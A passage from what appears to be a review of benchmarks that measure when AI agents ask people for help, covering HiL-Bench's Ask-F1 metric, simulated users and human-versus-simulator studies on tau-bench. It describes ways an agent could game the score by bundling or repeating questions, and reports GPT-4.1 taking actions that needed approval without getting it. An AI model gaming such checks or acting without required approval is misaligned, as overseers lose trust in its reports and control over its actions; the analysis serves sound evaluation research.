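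The paper's results for ten models show the same thing on a larger scale. The models' ranking by pass rate across both kinds of task has a rank correlation of 0.96 with recall, 0.84 with Ask-F1 and −0.22 with precision, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Recall therefore predicts completion better than Ask-F1 does, and precision adds information about the burden on the helper. Reporting recall and precision separately, as Elfeki and colleagues do, is more useful than reporting Ask-F1 alone.

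Even recall doesn't fully predict task success, because an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task to pass it. Suppose each task has four blockers. An agent that resolves all four in half its tasks and none in the rest can pass half its tasks. An agent that resolves two in every task has the same average recall but can't pass any.

GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed about 20% of tasks, but their Ask-F1 scores were 30% and 43%. GLM's 42% recall and 23% precision imply that it asked about seven questions per task, compared with about five for Gemini. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, explains the result by saying that GLM asks fewer questions, which these figures rule out, and that it turns the answers into finished tasks more efficiently, which may well be true.

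### The exchange rate inside Ask-F1

Ask-F1 avoids an explicit price per request, but it contains an implicit one. If every relevant question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2*h* ÷ (*n* + *k*),

where *h* is the number of resolved blockers, *n* the number of questions and *k* the number of blockers. One more question always raises *n* by one, and it raises *h* by one only if it is relevant. The expected score therefore rises if the chance that the question is relevant exceeds *h* ÷ (*n* + *k*), which is half the current Ask-F1.

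An agent with an Ask-F1 of 40% should thus ask any question with more than a 20% chance of being relevant, while one at 80% should ask only if the chance exceeds 40%. This threshold doesn't depend on how busy the helper is or how much damage a wrong guess would do. It also conflicts with the design of HiL-Bench, where the last unresolved blocker decides whether the task can succeed.

Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent asks three questions, all relevant, and scores 6/7, or 86%, but can't complete the task. Another asks six questions, two of them irrelevant, and resolves all four blockers. It can complete the task but scores 8/10, or 80%, even though most people would happily answer three more questions to get working software.

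GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 show the same conflict on the text-to-SQL tasks. GPT-5.5 has the higher Ask-F1 (59% vs. 57%) because 69% of its questions were relevant. But Opus resolved more blockers and passed 39% of the tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5, while asking roughly 1.5 more questions per task. A user who hardly minds being asked questions should prefer Opus, despite its lower Ask-F1.

The case for Ask-F1 is that both kinds of error do harm and there is no agreed weight for either. Elfeki and colleagues argue that an agent that asks 50 questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. A researcher who knows that missed blockers matter more could use the F-beta score, a standard variant of the harmonic mean that gives recall extra weight, but someone would still have to decide how much.

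Ask-F1 also gives every blocker the same weight. That is reasonable for predicting whether a task will pass, since any unresolved blocker makes it fail, but the score doesn't reflect the consequences of failure. One blocker in HiL-Bench concerns conflicting instructions about administrators' privileges, and a wrong guess could give someone access to private data. If another blocker concerned the exact separator between two pieces of text, a mistake would probably take a minute to fix.

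### Compound and repeated questions

An agent could raise its precision by bundling needless questions with needed ones. Suppose it has 12 questions about a task, and only four concern real blockers. If it asks all 12 separately, its precision is 33% and its Ask-F1 is 50%. If it instead sends four messages, each with one needed question and two needless ones, every message might count as relevant and both scores could reach 100%, even though the helper would still have to read all 12 questions.

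HiL-Bench limits this trick. Its judge rejects questions that are too broad and matches a compound question to at most one blocker, so an agent can't resolve everything with one long message. Elfeki and colleagues made this rule to keep the blockers independent, but it also makes the stand-in less helpful than a person. A person would answer all four parts of a clear message, but here the agent has to ask three of them again.

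Repeated questions are another possible loophole, because the published formula counts any question about a blocker as relevant, even one the agent has already asked. An agent that found one blocker in four questions could raise its precision from 25% to 62.5% by asking the successful question four more times. None of the four models in the main experiment seems to have benefited from this. Their average numbers of questions match what we would expect if each relevant question had resolved a new blocker.

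### Training and prompting agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also used the benchmark to train Qwen3 32B, a much weaker open model, by reinforcement learning. The model gained 0.3 for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. The researchers used these rewards instead of Ask-F1 because a single score at the end gives too little information about which questions were good.

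The rewards encourage more asking than Ask-F1 does. On a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 plus 0.25, and an irrelevant question loses 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward if its chance of being relevant exceeds 0.1/0.65, or about 15%, so a model could earn a higher reward by asking many questions that are probably irrelevant.

Both precision and recall improved. Elfeki and colleagues trained one version on 120 text-to-SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of the same kind. They report that Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% on text-to-SQL and from 4% to 21% on software. Pass rates rose from 11% to 24% on text-to-SQL and from 1% to 7% on software. The reward did not depend on completing the task, so the higher pass rates are some evidence that better questions lead to better results. But with 30 tasks in each test, the gains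 amount to about four extra tasks on text-to-SQL and two on software, which could be chance.

Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, though the improvement was smaller. In *HiL-Bench*, a summary for Scale's blog, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call this their most important finding and conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. A simpler explanation is that it learned to ask more often. The base model asked too little, and every task in HiL-Bench has at least three blockers, so a general habit of asking would help with both kinds of task. Tests on tasks with nothing missing could distinguish the two explanations, but HiL-Bench has no such tasks.

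The same gap affects *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of commercial coding tools. The researchers ran tools including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on HiL-Bench, first with default instructions and then with instructions written to make them ask. Codex's pass rate rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code's pass rate rose only from 3% to 15%. The tool improved most when the researchers stopped it from treating patterns in the existing code as answers. No set of instructions worked best for every tool, and some that helped one tool made another worse.

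The instructions that worked so well for Codex said that it must ask or it would fail, and that it must not rely on answers implied by the code. That is good advice on HiL-Bench, whose designers made sure that the code never contains the answer. In an ordinary project, it would produce many questions the agent could have answered itself. The results show that Codex can find many of the gaps when told to look for them, but they can't show whether it would refrain from asking when there are none. Trinh and colleagues found that recall remained the weak point for every tool even with the better instructions.

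### The current leaderboard

Newer models have closed much of the gap. On Scale Labs' leaderboard as of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are more than four points each way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The score column has no label, but the scores appear to be pass rates, because those of older models match their pass rates in the paper. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, has 4.3% on the leaderboard, while in the paper its pass rate is 4% and its Ask-F1 is 28%.

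Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so the test has probably changed, and scores from different dates may not be directly comparable. But GPT-5.4 has stayed at just under 10%, and no plausible change in the test would explain the gap between that and 80%.

It is less clear how much of the progress comes from better questions. Elfeki and colleagues checked that models from early 2026 couldn't pass by guessing, but stronger models might guess better. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so newer models may have trained on them. Running the leading models without ask_human, and comparing their scores on the public and private tasks, would help settle both points. The ranking also leaves out precision, so an agent could reach the top by asking 50 questions per task, which Ask-F1 was meant to discourage.

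### Questions that nobody listed

HiL-Bench counts a question as irrelevant if the annotators didn't list its subject as a blocker. They weren't allowed to list anything with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced developer could guess it. An agent therefore loses precision if it checks whether three retries would be acceptable, or if it asks permission before deleting a table. Several rounds of human review make it less likely that the list omits a real blocker, but a question about something not on the list can still be useful.

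Another definition, which doesn't need a list, counts a question as necessary if different answers would lead to different results. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *CONTRA* to filter an agent's questions about programming tasks. For each question, their method generates two plausible answers, has a language model write three programs for each answer, and runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. The question passes if at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't ask which Alex to call when only one Alex has a work number.

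Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones, using a list of correct questions for the incomplete tasks. In their scoring, repeated questions and questions about complete tasks both lower precision, which avoids two of HiL-Bench's problems.

Their results also suggest how much a list can miss. On average across four models, only 22% of the questions that passed the program test matched a new entry on the list, though all of them had also passed checks that they were relevant and that the instructions didn't already answer them. Some of the other 78% were probably repeats, questions about complete tasks, or products of faulty programs. Others may have pointed to real gaps missing from the list, but the published figures don't show how many.

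The program test also discards some questions that are on the list. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the version that used GPT-5-mini, recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%, while precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%. The test can wrongly discard a question when two groups of programs give the same outputs on seven inputs but differ on an eighth.

Whether the test is worth having depends on which score is used. Removing the test lowered F1 from 35.4% to 32.6%, but raised a measure that gives more credit for finding listed questions early from 34.3% to 37.1%. In the usual form of such measures, a relevant fifth question gets 39% as much credit as a relevant first one. Ask-F1 ignores timing, so an agent gets full credit for a question even if it asks after writing code that the answer will force it to replace.

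## Who answers the agent's questions in these tests?

Every score described so far depends on the answers the agent receives. In most tests, these answers come from a *stand-in*, a program that answers in place of a human helper. Stand-ins differ mainly in what they know and how they can fail.

| Helper | What it knows | What the test leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect helper | The correct answer | Mistakes, delays and refusals | Labelling the correct answers |
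| Scripted answerer | A list of registered facts | Useful questions that nobody listed | Writing the list |
| Stronger model | Whatever it can work out | The user's private wishes | Running a second model |
| Simulated user | Notes on what the person wants | Much of people's impatience and confusion | Running the model and checking its replies |
| Statistical helper | The correct answer, which it gives only at a set rate | Any link between a question and the helper's mistakes | Finding realistic rates |
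| Fitted simulator | Patterns in records of real people | Behaviour missing from the records | Collecting the records |
| Real participants | What they happen to know | Ordinary working conditions, in many studies | Recruitment and people's time |

### Helpers that know the right answer

Ren and colleagues assumed a perfect helper when they tested KnowNo, and they say their setup doesn't consider human error. In the food-sorting test, they simulated a person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and Skittles. With a perfect helper, the robot ends up with a wrong plan only if it had already ruled out the right option, so the test measures the planner alone.

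Human error could break KnowNo's success guarantee. The robot asked for help on 58% of steps, so if the person picked a wrong option one time in ten, about 5.8% of steps would go wrong. Assuming the mistakes are independent and requests are equally common in all trials, success on a three-step plan would fall from 76% to about 64%, below the 75% target.

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives the helper even more knowledge. The agent looks for household objects in a simulator built from images of real homes. When it asks for help, an "advisor" uses a full map and the agent's exact position to work out the best next moves, then describes them ("Go forward three steps, turn left"). The researchers call this perfect knowledge a simplification, since a helper only needs some advantage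 over the agent.

*Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) uses a more limited helper. Its simulated assistants stand at scattered points in each home, notice the agent only within two metres, and know only certain routes. They give directions that people wrote for an earlier dataset. However, the program still uses true distances to choose the route that leads closest to the object, and when the agent leaves the route, it also receives an image of the view at the goal. Someone who knew only a few routes could rarely identify the best one or provide that image.

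In homes it had not seen during training, the agent succeeded on 8.1% of tasks without help and 45.4% with an average of 4.4 requests per task. When it asked at random, it succeeded on 36.0% with 6.6 requests. When a program followed the directions perfectly on the agent's behalf, success rose to 79.0% with 3.0 requests. Most of the agent's remaining failures therefore came from misunderstanding good directions. This would be hard to establish if the quality of the directions also varied.

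### Scripted answerers and stronger models

In HiL-Bench, a scripted tool called `ask_human` answers the agent's questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) applies similar rules to ordinary conversations with a language model. Its simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when a question matches it, and credits each detail only once. Questions that match nothing get a short reply with no clues.

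Fixed replies keep the test the same for every agent, but they don't reflect how a helper can see what the agent is trying to do. For example, a person asked which day they need a meeting room might add that they also need a projector, while a fixed reply would give only the day.

The agent's questions may go to a stronger model that knows nothing about the user but is better at the task. In one test in *Magentic-UI*, OpenAI's o4-mini played the user for a web agent that ran on the weaker GPT-4o. Success on the 162 research questions rose from 30.3% to 42.6%, although the agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks, an average of 1.7 times in each of those. That is 20 more successes, but the agent asked for help in only seven tasks. At least 13 of the extra successes must therefore have come from the simulated user's comments on plans, the final answers it gave when the agent had none, or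 chance differences between runs.

This kind of test can't easily separate the value of asking from the value of using a better model. When the researchers ran the whole web agent on o4-mini, it scored 42.5% on GAIA, the benchmark that supplied the test questions. The two scores may come from different sets of GAIA questions, but they suggest that anyone with access to o4-mini could have used it for the whole task. A stronger model also can't answer questions about what a person wants, such as whether they need the room on Thursday or Friday.

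Sometimes the stronger model is the actual helper, not a stand-in. The robot policy that consults GPT-6 Astra in its test would consult the same model in real use.

### Simulated users who hold the missing information

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, studied what happens when coding agents receive vague instructions. They took 500 real reports of software problems and had GPT-4o write a short summary of each that left out the important details. Each agent then worked in three conditions:

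- with the full report and no way to ask questions
- with only the summary and no way to ask questions
- with the summary and a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full report.

The simulated user could reveal only what was in its notes and otherwise had to reply, "I don't have that information". The researchers say they wanted to supply missing information in a controlled way, not to imitate real users.

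Help raised success by up to 74% compared with the summary alone, and the improvement was statistically significant for all six models. With help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Llama asked the fewest questions, averaging 2.6, and Qwen 3 Coder asked the most, averaging 6.0.

The researchers told the agents that the user had useful hidden details and instructed them to ask, because without such instructions they hardly ever did. These results therefore measure how well agents use answers. A separate test measured whether they recognise when to ask, by making questions optional and mixing full reports with summaries. When the instructions strongly encouraged questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 18% of the summaries and asked unnecessarily on 3% of the full reports. With neutral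 instructions, those figures were 44% and 8%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions.

### Changing how much the helper takes part

In *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the helper is a simulated person, played by GPT-4.1 by default. The benchmark adapts 397 tasks so that this person can supply information, comment on the agent's work, or approve and take over actions. Researchers can turn each of these on or off and change the person's personality and how much initiative they take.

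The table shows results with GPT-4.1 as the agent. In the "with help" column, the simulated person mainly responds to requests. The last column shows how much success varied across three personalities in the same role.

| Tasks | Number | Success alone | Success with help | Spread between personalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% | 6.5 points |
| Bargaining | 27 | 7.4% | 33.3% | 63.0 points |
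| Coding | 115 | 39.1% | 52.2% | 21.8 points |
| Research | 30 | 13.3% | 66.7% | 33.4 points |
| Retail | 94 | 34.0% | 42.6% | 3.7 points |
| Telecom | 100 | 2.0% | 9.0% | 2.6 points |

In coding and bargaining, changing the simulated person's personality made a bigger difference than adding the person. Part of the variation in bargaining is probably because some personalities negotiate harder, which makes the task itself more difficult. But personality also affected coding, which involves no negotiation. A benchmark that uses one cooperative personality could therefore greatly overstate or understate the benefit of asking.

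A helper that volunteers information can also raise the score even if the agent's questions don't improve. When the simulated person offered relevant facts at a fixed point in the task, success rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. The volunteered facts turned 27 failed tasks into successes but caused 13 previously successful tasks to fail, in some cases because the information came too early or distracted the agent.

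HAS-Bench also rates whether requests for permission were justified. A language model reads the record of the task and judges whether each request came at a good time and concerned an action that was risky, ambiguous or restricted by policy. In the coding tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for its clarifying questions but only 0.15 for its permission requests, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

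The rating covers only tasks in which the agent asks for permission, so an agent that never asks gets no score instead of a bad one. The rating should therefore appear beside a measure of unauthorised actions. On tasks with actions that required approval, GPT-4.1 always avoided unauthorised actions when it could only ask for permission, but did so 51% of the time when it could only ask clarifying questions.

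### Statistical and fitted helpers

A *statistical helper* answers, delays or makes mistakes at rates the researcher sets. For example, in Wang, Liu and Wang's model of agents that share one person, the person has a fixed probability of being free in each period. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) keeps the simulated user the same and varies how much of the user's information reaches the agent.

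With such a helper, a researcher can vary the rates of wrong and missing answers and calculate how much the result changes. Suppose the helper in the 100-task example answers 70% of requests correctly, ignores 20% and answers 10% wrongly. If the agent works alone when it gets no reply and fails when it gets a wrong one, it completes about 76 tasks instead of 84 when it asks for help on the 30 it is least confident about. However, a fixed error rate treats all questions alike, while people are more likely to answer hard questions wrongly.

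A *fitted simulator* is built from records of how real people behaved. For example, Nanavati and colleagues used data from their virtual-office experiment to build a model that predicts when people will help a robot. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) notes that researchers also train language models on real conversations with agents, because models prompted to act as users tend to revert to the polite, cooperative style of an assistant. Records are expensive to collect, and they may not reliably predict how people would respond to a new agent that asks different questions.

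### Real participants

Studies with real participants can also be unrealistic. *VADER* (2024) tested robots that detect their own failures and ask people or other robots for help. Participants watched the robots continuously until something went wrong. The researchers acknowledge that, in practice, a robot would approach someone only when it needed help. Someone who has been watching already knows what the robot was doing, so its request is easier to answer.

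*Magentic-UI* also includes a study of 12 people, who each supervised three web tasks at once. They often edited the agent's plan to add their own preferences. Some noticed mistakes but did not correct them. One saw the agent take aquarium ticket prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

The paper describes its results with simulated users as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But real users can also miss or ignore errors, so their feedback could just as well be less valuable than simulated feedback. The study doesn't show which is true, because it reports people's experiences and not how many tasks they completed with and without help.

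### Leaked solutions

A simulated user that gives away too much makes the agent's questions look better than they are. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes one that answered vague questions, such as whether it had anything to add, by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. During training, the agent soon learned to ask these questions over and over. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training but kept the standard one for testing, so vague questions may still score too well in their tests.

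*Magentic-UI* reports how often its simulated user leaked answers. In its second test, GPT-4o played the user and had a human-written plan for each question. These plans often contained the answer. The researchers adjusted the user's instructions until it gave the answer away in only 6%, or about eight, of the tasks where the agent supplied the final answer.

This check leaves out the roughly 29 tasks in which the simulated user supplied the final answer, possibly directly from its notes. Those answers could account for most of the 35 extra successes that help produced.

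Researchers check for leaks of the hidden information at several points. *MemAudit* (2026), which tests what agents remember about simulated users, has a separate model read only the task description before any conversation begins and reject or rewrite any task that gives the information away. HiL-Bench runs its tasks without help for a similar reason. Neither check detects a stand-in for the user that says too much later. To prevent that, *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) limits its simulated user to prepared replies when the agent asks for more information, while *iPrefBench* (2026) tells its simulated user to answer only what the agent explicitly asks and has people check that it does.

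Another useful check is to test an agent whose only question is "Is there anything else I should know?" If it does almost as well as agents that ask specific questions, their success depends mostly on what the stand-in volunteers.

### Answers that no person could give

A simulated helper can follow its rules perfectly and still know things a real one wouldn't. In the *Ambig-SWE* tests, the simulated user had a list of the files that needed changing and a discussion between the software's developers, though someone who has just reported a problem often knows neither.

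Vijayvargiya and colleagues recorded when agents obtained the file locations, so we can estimate how much the locations mattered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got them for 9% of the reports and solved 60% of those, compared with 38% of the rest. DeepSeek-V2 got them for 31% and solved 13% of those, compared with 5% of the rest. If the agents had done no better on these reports than on the others, Sonnet's overall success would have fallen from about 40% to 38%, and DeepSeek's from 7.3% to 4.6%, a loss of more than a third. The estimate is rough because the reports on which agents asked for locations may have involved different kinds of problem from the rest.

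One safeguard is to give the stand-in only what a real user would know and let it say it doesn't know the rest. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes an "amateur" user who answers very simple questions and says "I don't know" to the others. Wu and colleagues had people check a sample of HAS-Bench scenarios for realism, which could also catch a simulated customer who knows too much. A more direct check would be to give people the same background notes and questions as the stand-in and see how many of the questions they can answer.

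### Shared blind spots

Using the same model as both the agent and the helper can also hide badly worded questions. If an agent asks, "Do you want the standard version?", a person may not know which version that is, but another copy of the model may interpret the question exactly as the agent meant it and give a useful answer.

GPT-4o played both the agent and the simulated user in the second *Magentic-UI* test. In the HAS-Bench results above, GPT-4.1 was the agent, the simulated person and the judge, so the 0.99 for clarifying questions is GPT-4.1's rating of its own questions. The rating may be right, but it is weak evidence that people would find the questions clear. In *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o wrote the summaries, played the user and rated how informative the answers were, but none of the agents ran on it.

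The usual check is to repeat the test with a different model as the helper. Wu and colleagues did this with three other models on some of the HAS-Bench tasks. *Not Every User Says It All* also varied the model during training. It trained one copy of a small agent with a 20-billion-parameter model as the user and another with a 120-billion-parameter model, then tested both copies with both users. Early in training, each copy did better with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. Each score came from 102 runs, so those gaps are only about four and nine runs, and the pattern disappeared with more training.

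The judge can also share the agent's blind spots. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tests each assistant with simulated users it hasn't trained with and has models from three companies vote on the quality of its answers.

Even agreement between several models doesn't prove they are right. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six language models with real people's answers to 60 survey questions in 12 countries. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all make. The study used real answers from seven of the countries to estimate part of the shared error and correct it in the other five, which reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The correction didn't change how much the models disagreed. Replies to help requests may differ from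 survey answers in this respect, but the result suggests that checking a model that stands in for a person requires at least some human data.

### The case for stand-ins

The simplest reason to use stand-ins for people is that they save time. Nguyen and Daumé's agent made about 22,000 help requests in one test on roughly 5,000 tasks. If a person took 30 seconds to answer each one, a single run would take over 180 hours, and comparing several ways of asking would multiply that. Training takes even more requests, many of them pointless because the agent hasn't yet learned when to ask.

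Stand-ins also make tests repeatable. A program can start every test with the same knowledge, while a person remembers earlier questions and may be more tired or more helpful by the time the next agent asks. *MemAudit* adds that researchers need a synthetic user to decide in advance exactly what the user knows and control what the user reveals, without putting anyone's private information at risk.

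The strongest scientific argument for using a stand-in for a human helper is that it can separate the decision to ask from the quality of the answer. If two agents get help from the same perfect helper, neither can score higher because it got a more knowledgeable or patient person. Researchers can then change the helper while keeping the agent the same, as in HAS-Bench.

This works only if the agents ask questions of similar difficulty. Suppose two agents both perform like the one in the 100-task example, where a perfect helper raises the number of successes from 60 to 84. If a real user can answer only half of the first agent's technical questions but 95% of the second agent's simple ones, the first completes about 72 tasks and the second about 83.

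Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the simulated user didn't know, while the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked how the software was supposed to behave. A perfect helper would have answered both kinds of question equally well.

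## Do simulated users behave like the people they replace?

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to give a real person the same role and compare the results. Two research groups did this in 2026 with τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model normally plays the customer. Both found that simulated customers are much more polite than people and that an agent's success rate depends on who plays the customer.

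### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, so the customer wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. A language model receives the customer's instructions and writes the customer's messages. The agent can't see the instructions, so it has to ask the customer what they want, look up the orders, follow the shop's written rules and make the changes.

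The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages include the information the customer wanted, in this case $54.04 and $41.64. This check needs no human judge, but it works only if each set of instructions has one right outcome. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and reworded any instructions that proved ambiguous. Some faults remain even after later revisions. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that some tasks are impossible and others have no fixed right answer.

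Yao and colleagues knew the simulated customer was imperfect. In one conversation, it accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking the lamp's features. They argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents should be able to deal with all of them. This defence works only if simulated customers make roughly the same mistakes as people, about as often.

### Changing who plays the customer

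*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. On the retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or may have seen the tasks during training. Scores also differ between newer simulators. In *GAUGE* (2026), the same agent earned an average reward of 0.32 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user and 0.21 with GPT-5.4.

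The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. Each person did four tasks, and most groups had about 40 people.

With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for simulated customers on the same tasks. To see whether the two agreed at each level of difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a *calibration error*:

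calibration error = the sum, over difficulty levels, of *w* × |success with people − success with simulated users|,

where *w* is the share of the human conversations at that level. A score of zero means that the success rates match at every level. For US participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. This is much larger than the overall gap of 4.8 points because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall figure. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

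Part of this pattern would appear even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and the task will then count as one of the hardest. The agent would do better on average in new conversations about that task, whoever played the customer. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this effect alone would produce a calibration error of nearly 9 points. It would raise success on the hardest tasks from 0 to about 14%, which is less than half the rise with people. It would hardly change success on the 60% tasks, so the overestimate there is harder to explain this way, although it is based on only three tasks.

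The same problem affects an experiment in which the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers took as a sign that difficulty depends on how the customer behaves. But under the same assumption about true success rates, repeating the five runs unchanged would also move about 11 tasks.

### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

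Calibration also varied between groups. The calibration error was 11.7 points for White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. This difference in success remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference in success was nearly 19 points, though one of the two groups had only 22 people that age.

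The simulated success rate of 50.0% is therefore almost right for one group and more than 10 points too high for the other. The study doesn't establish why the groups differ. Their messages were similar in length and politeness, but the agent chose the right action and got its details wrong in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

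The reasons for failure also differed between people and simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 22 failures and the customer alone for 18. With people, they blamed the agent for 11 and the customer for 28. More of the failures with people came from ambiguity, misunderstandings or requests that the customer only partly passed on. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would probably miss this and work on making the agent carry out instructions more accurately.

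### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 US participants and 31 simulators on all 165 tasks and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other.

The *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100, is the plain average of six scores. Four compare behaviour: how the customer communicates, how much information they give, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth measures how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match people's ratings.

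Each behaviour score averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If the simulator's value is *M* and the human value is *H*, the score for that measure is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*).

People used polite words in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of about 48. Equal values would give 100.

| Customer | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error (points) | Index |
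|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| CoSER-8B | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 10.9 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 13.9 | 59.2 |

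DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were often no better at playing a customer. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The index is less useful for choosing a simulator when only the agent's success rate matters. GPT-4o's writing is very unlike a person's, but its calibration error is 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 has a higher index (73.5) but a calibration error of 17.2 points. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the index's parts separately.

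The behaviour scores also compare averages, so a simulator could score well even if its customers varied little. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) addresses this by comparing how traits are distributed across collections of real and simulated conversations.

### Do simulated customers make the test easier?

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators, as scored by τ-bench's own rule. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models acting as users than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the simulated customer volunteers details, stays calm and goes along with whatever the agent suggests.

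The size of the effect depends heavily on the simulator. The simulator that reached 77.8% raised success by 14 points. GPT-4o can't have raised it by more than about 10, because the overall gap in success can't be larger than the calibration error.

All four models trained specifically to imitate people, including CoSER-8B and UserLM-8B, produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following complicated instructions, and cite their low index scores, but the models could also have been realistically difficult customers. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent, which supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation. The index scores are weaker evidence, because CoSER-8B's 67.2 is higher than the scores of several general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.

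A simulator's mistakes can also go unnoticed when the agent succeeds. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful conversations on τ-bench-style tasks. It scores simulated users on how well they follow their instructions, not on how realistic they are. A simulated customer who never misunderstood or forgot anything would get a perfect score, but the failed conversations that Seshadri and colleagues read suggest that few people are like that.

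In both human studies, agents succeeded more often on average with simulated customers than with real people. The studies seem to disagree about hard tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimates the agent, but their method of sorting tasks by difficulty explains some of that result. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by average success across all the simulators, which makes chance much less of a problem.

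The human success rates of 45.2% and 63.6% aren't directly comparable. The studies used different agents, and Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model discard conversations in which the participant played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. This filtering probably raised the human success rate in their study, so the gap between people and simulators might have been larger without it.

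### Short answers and volunteered details

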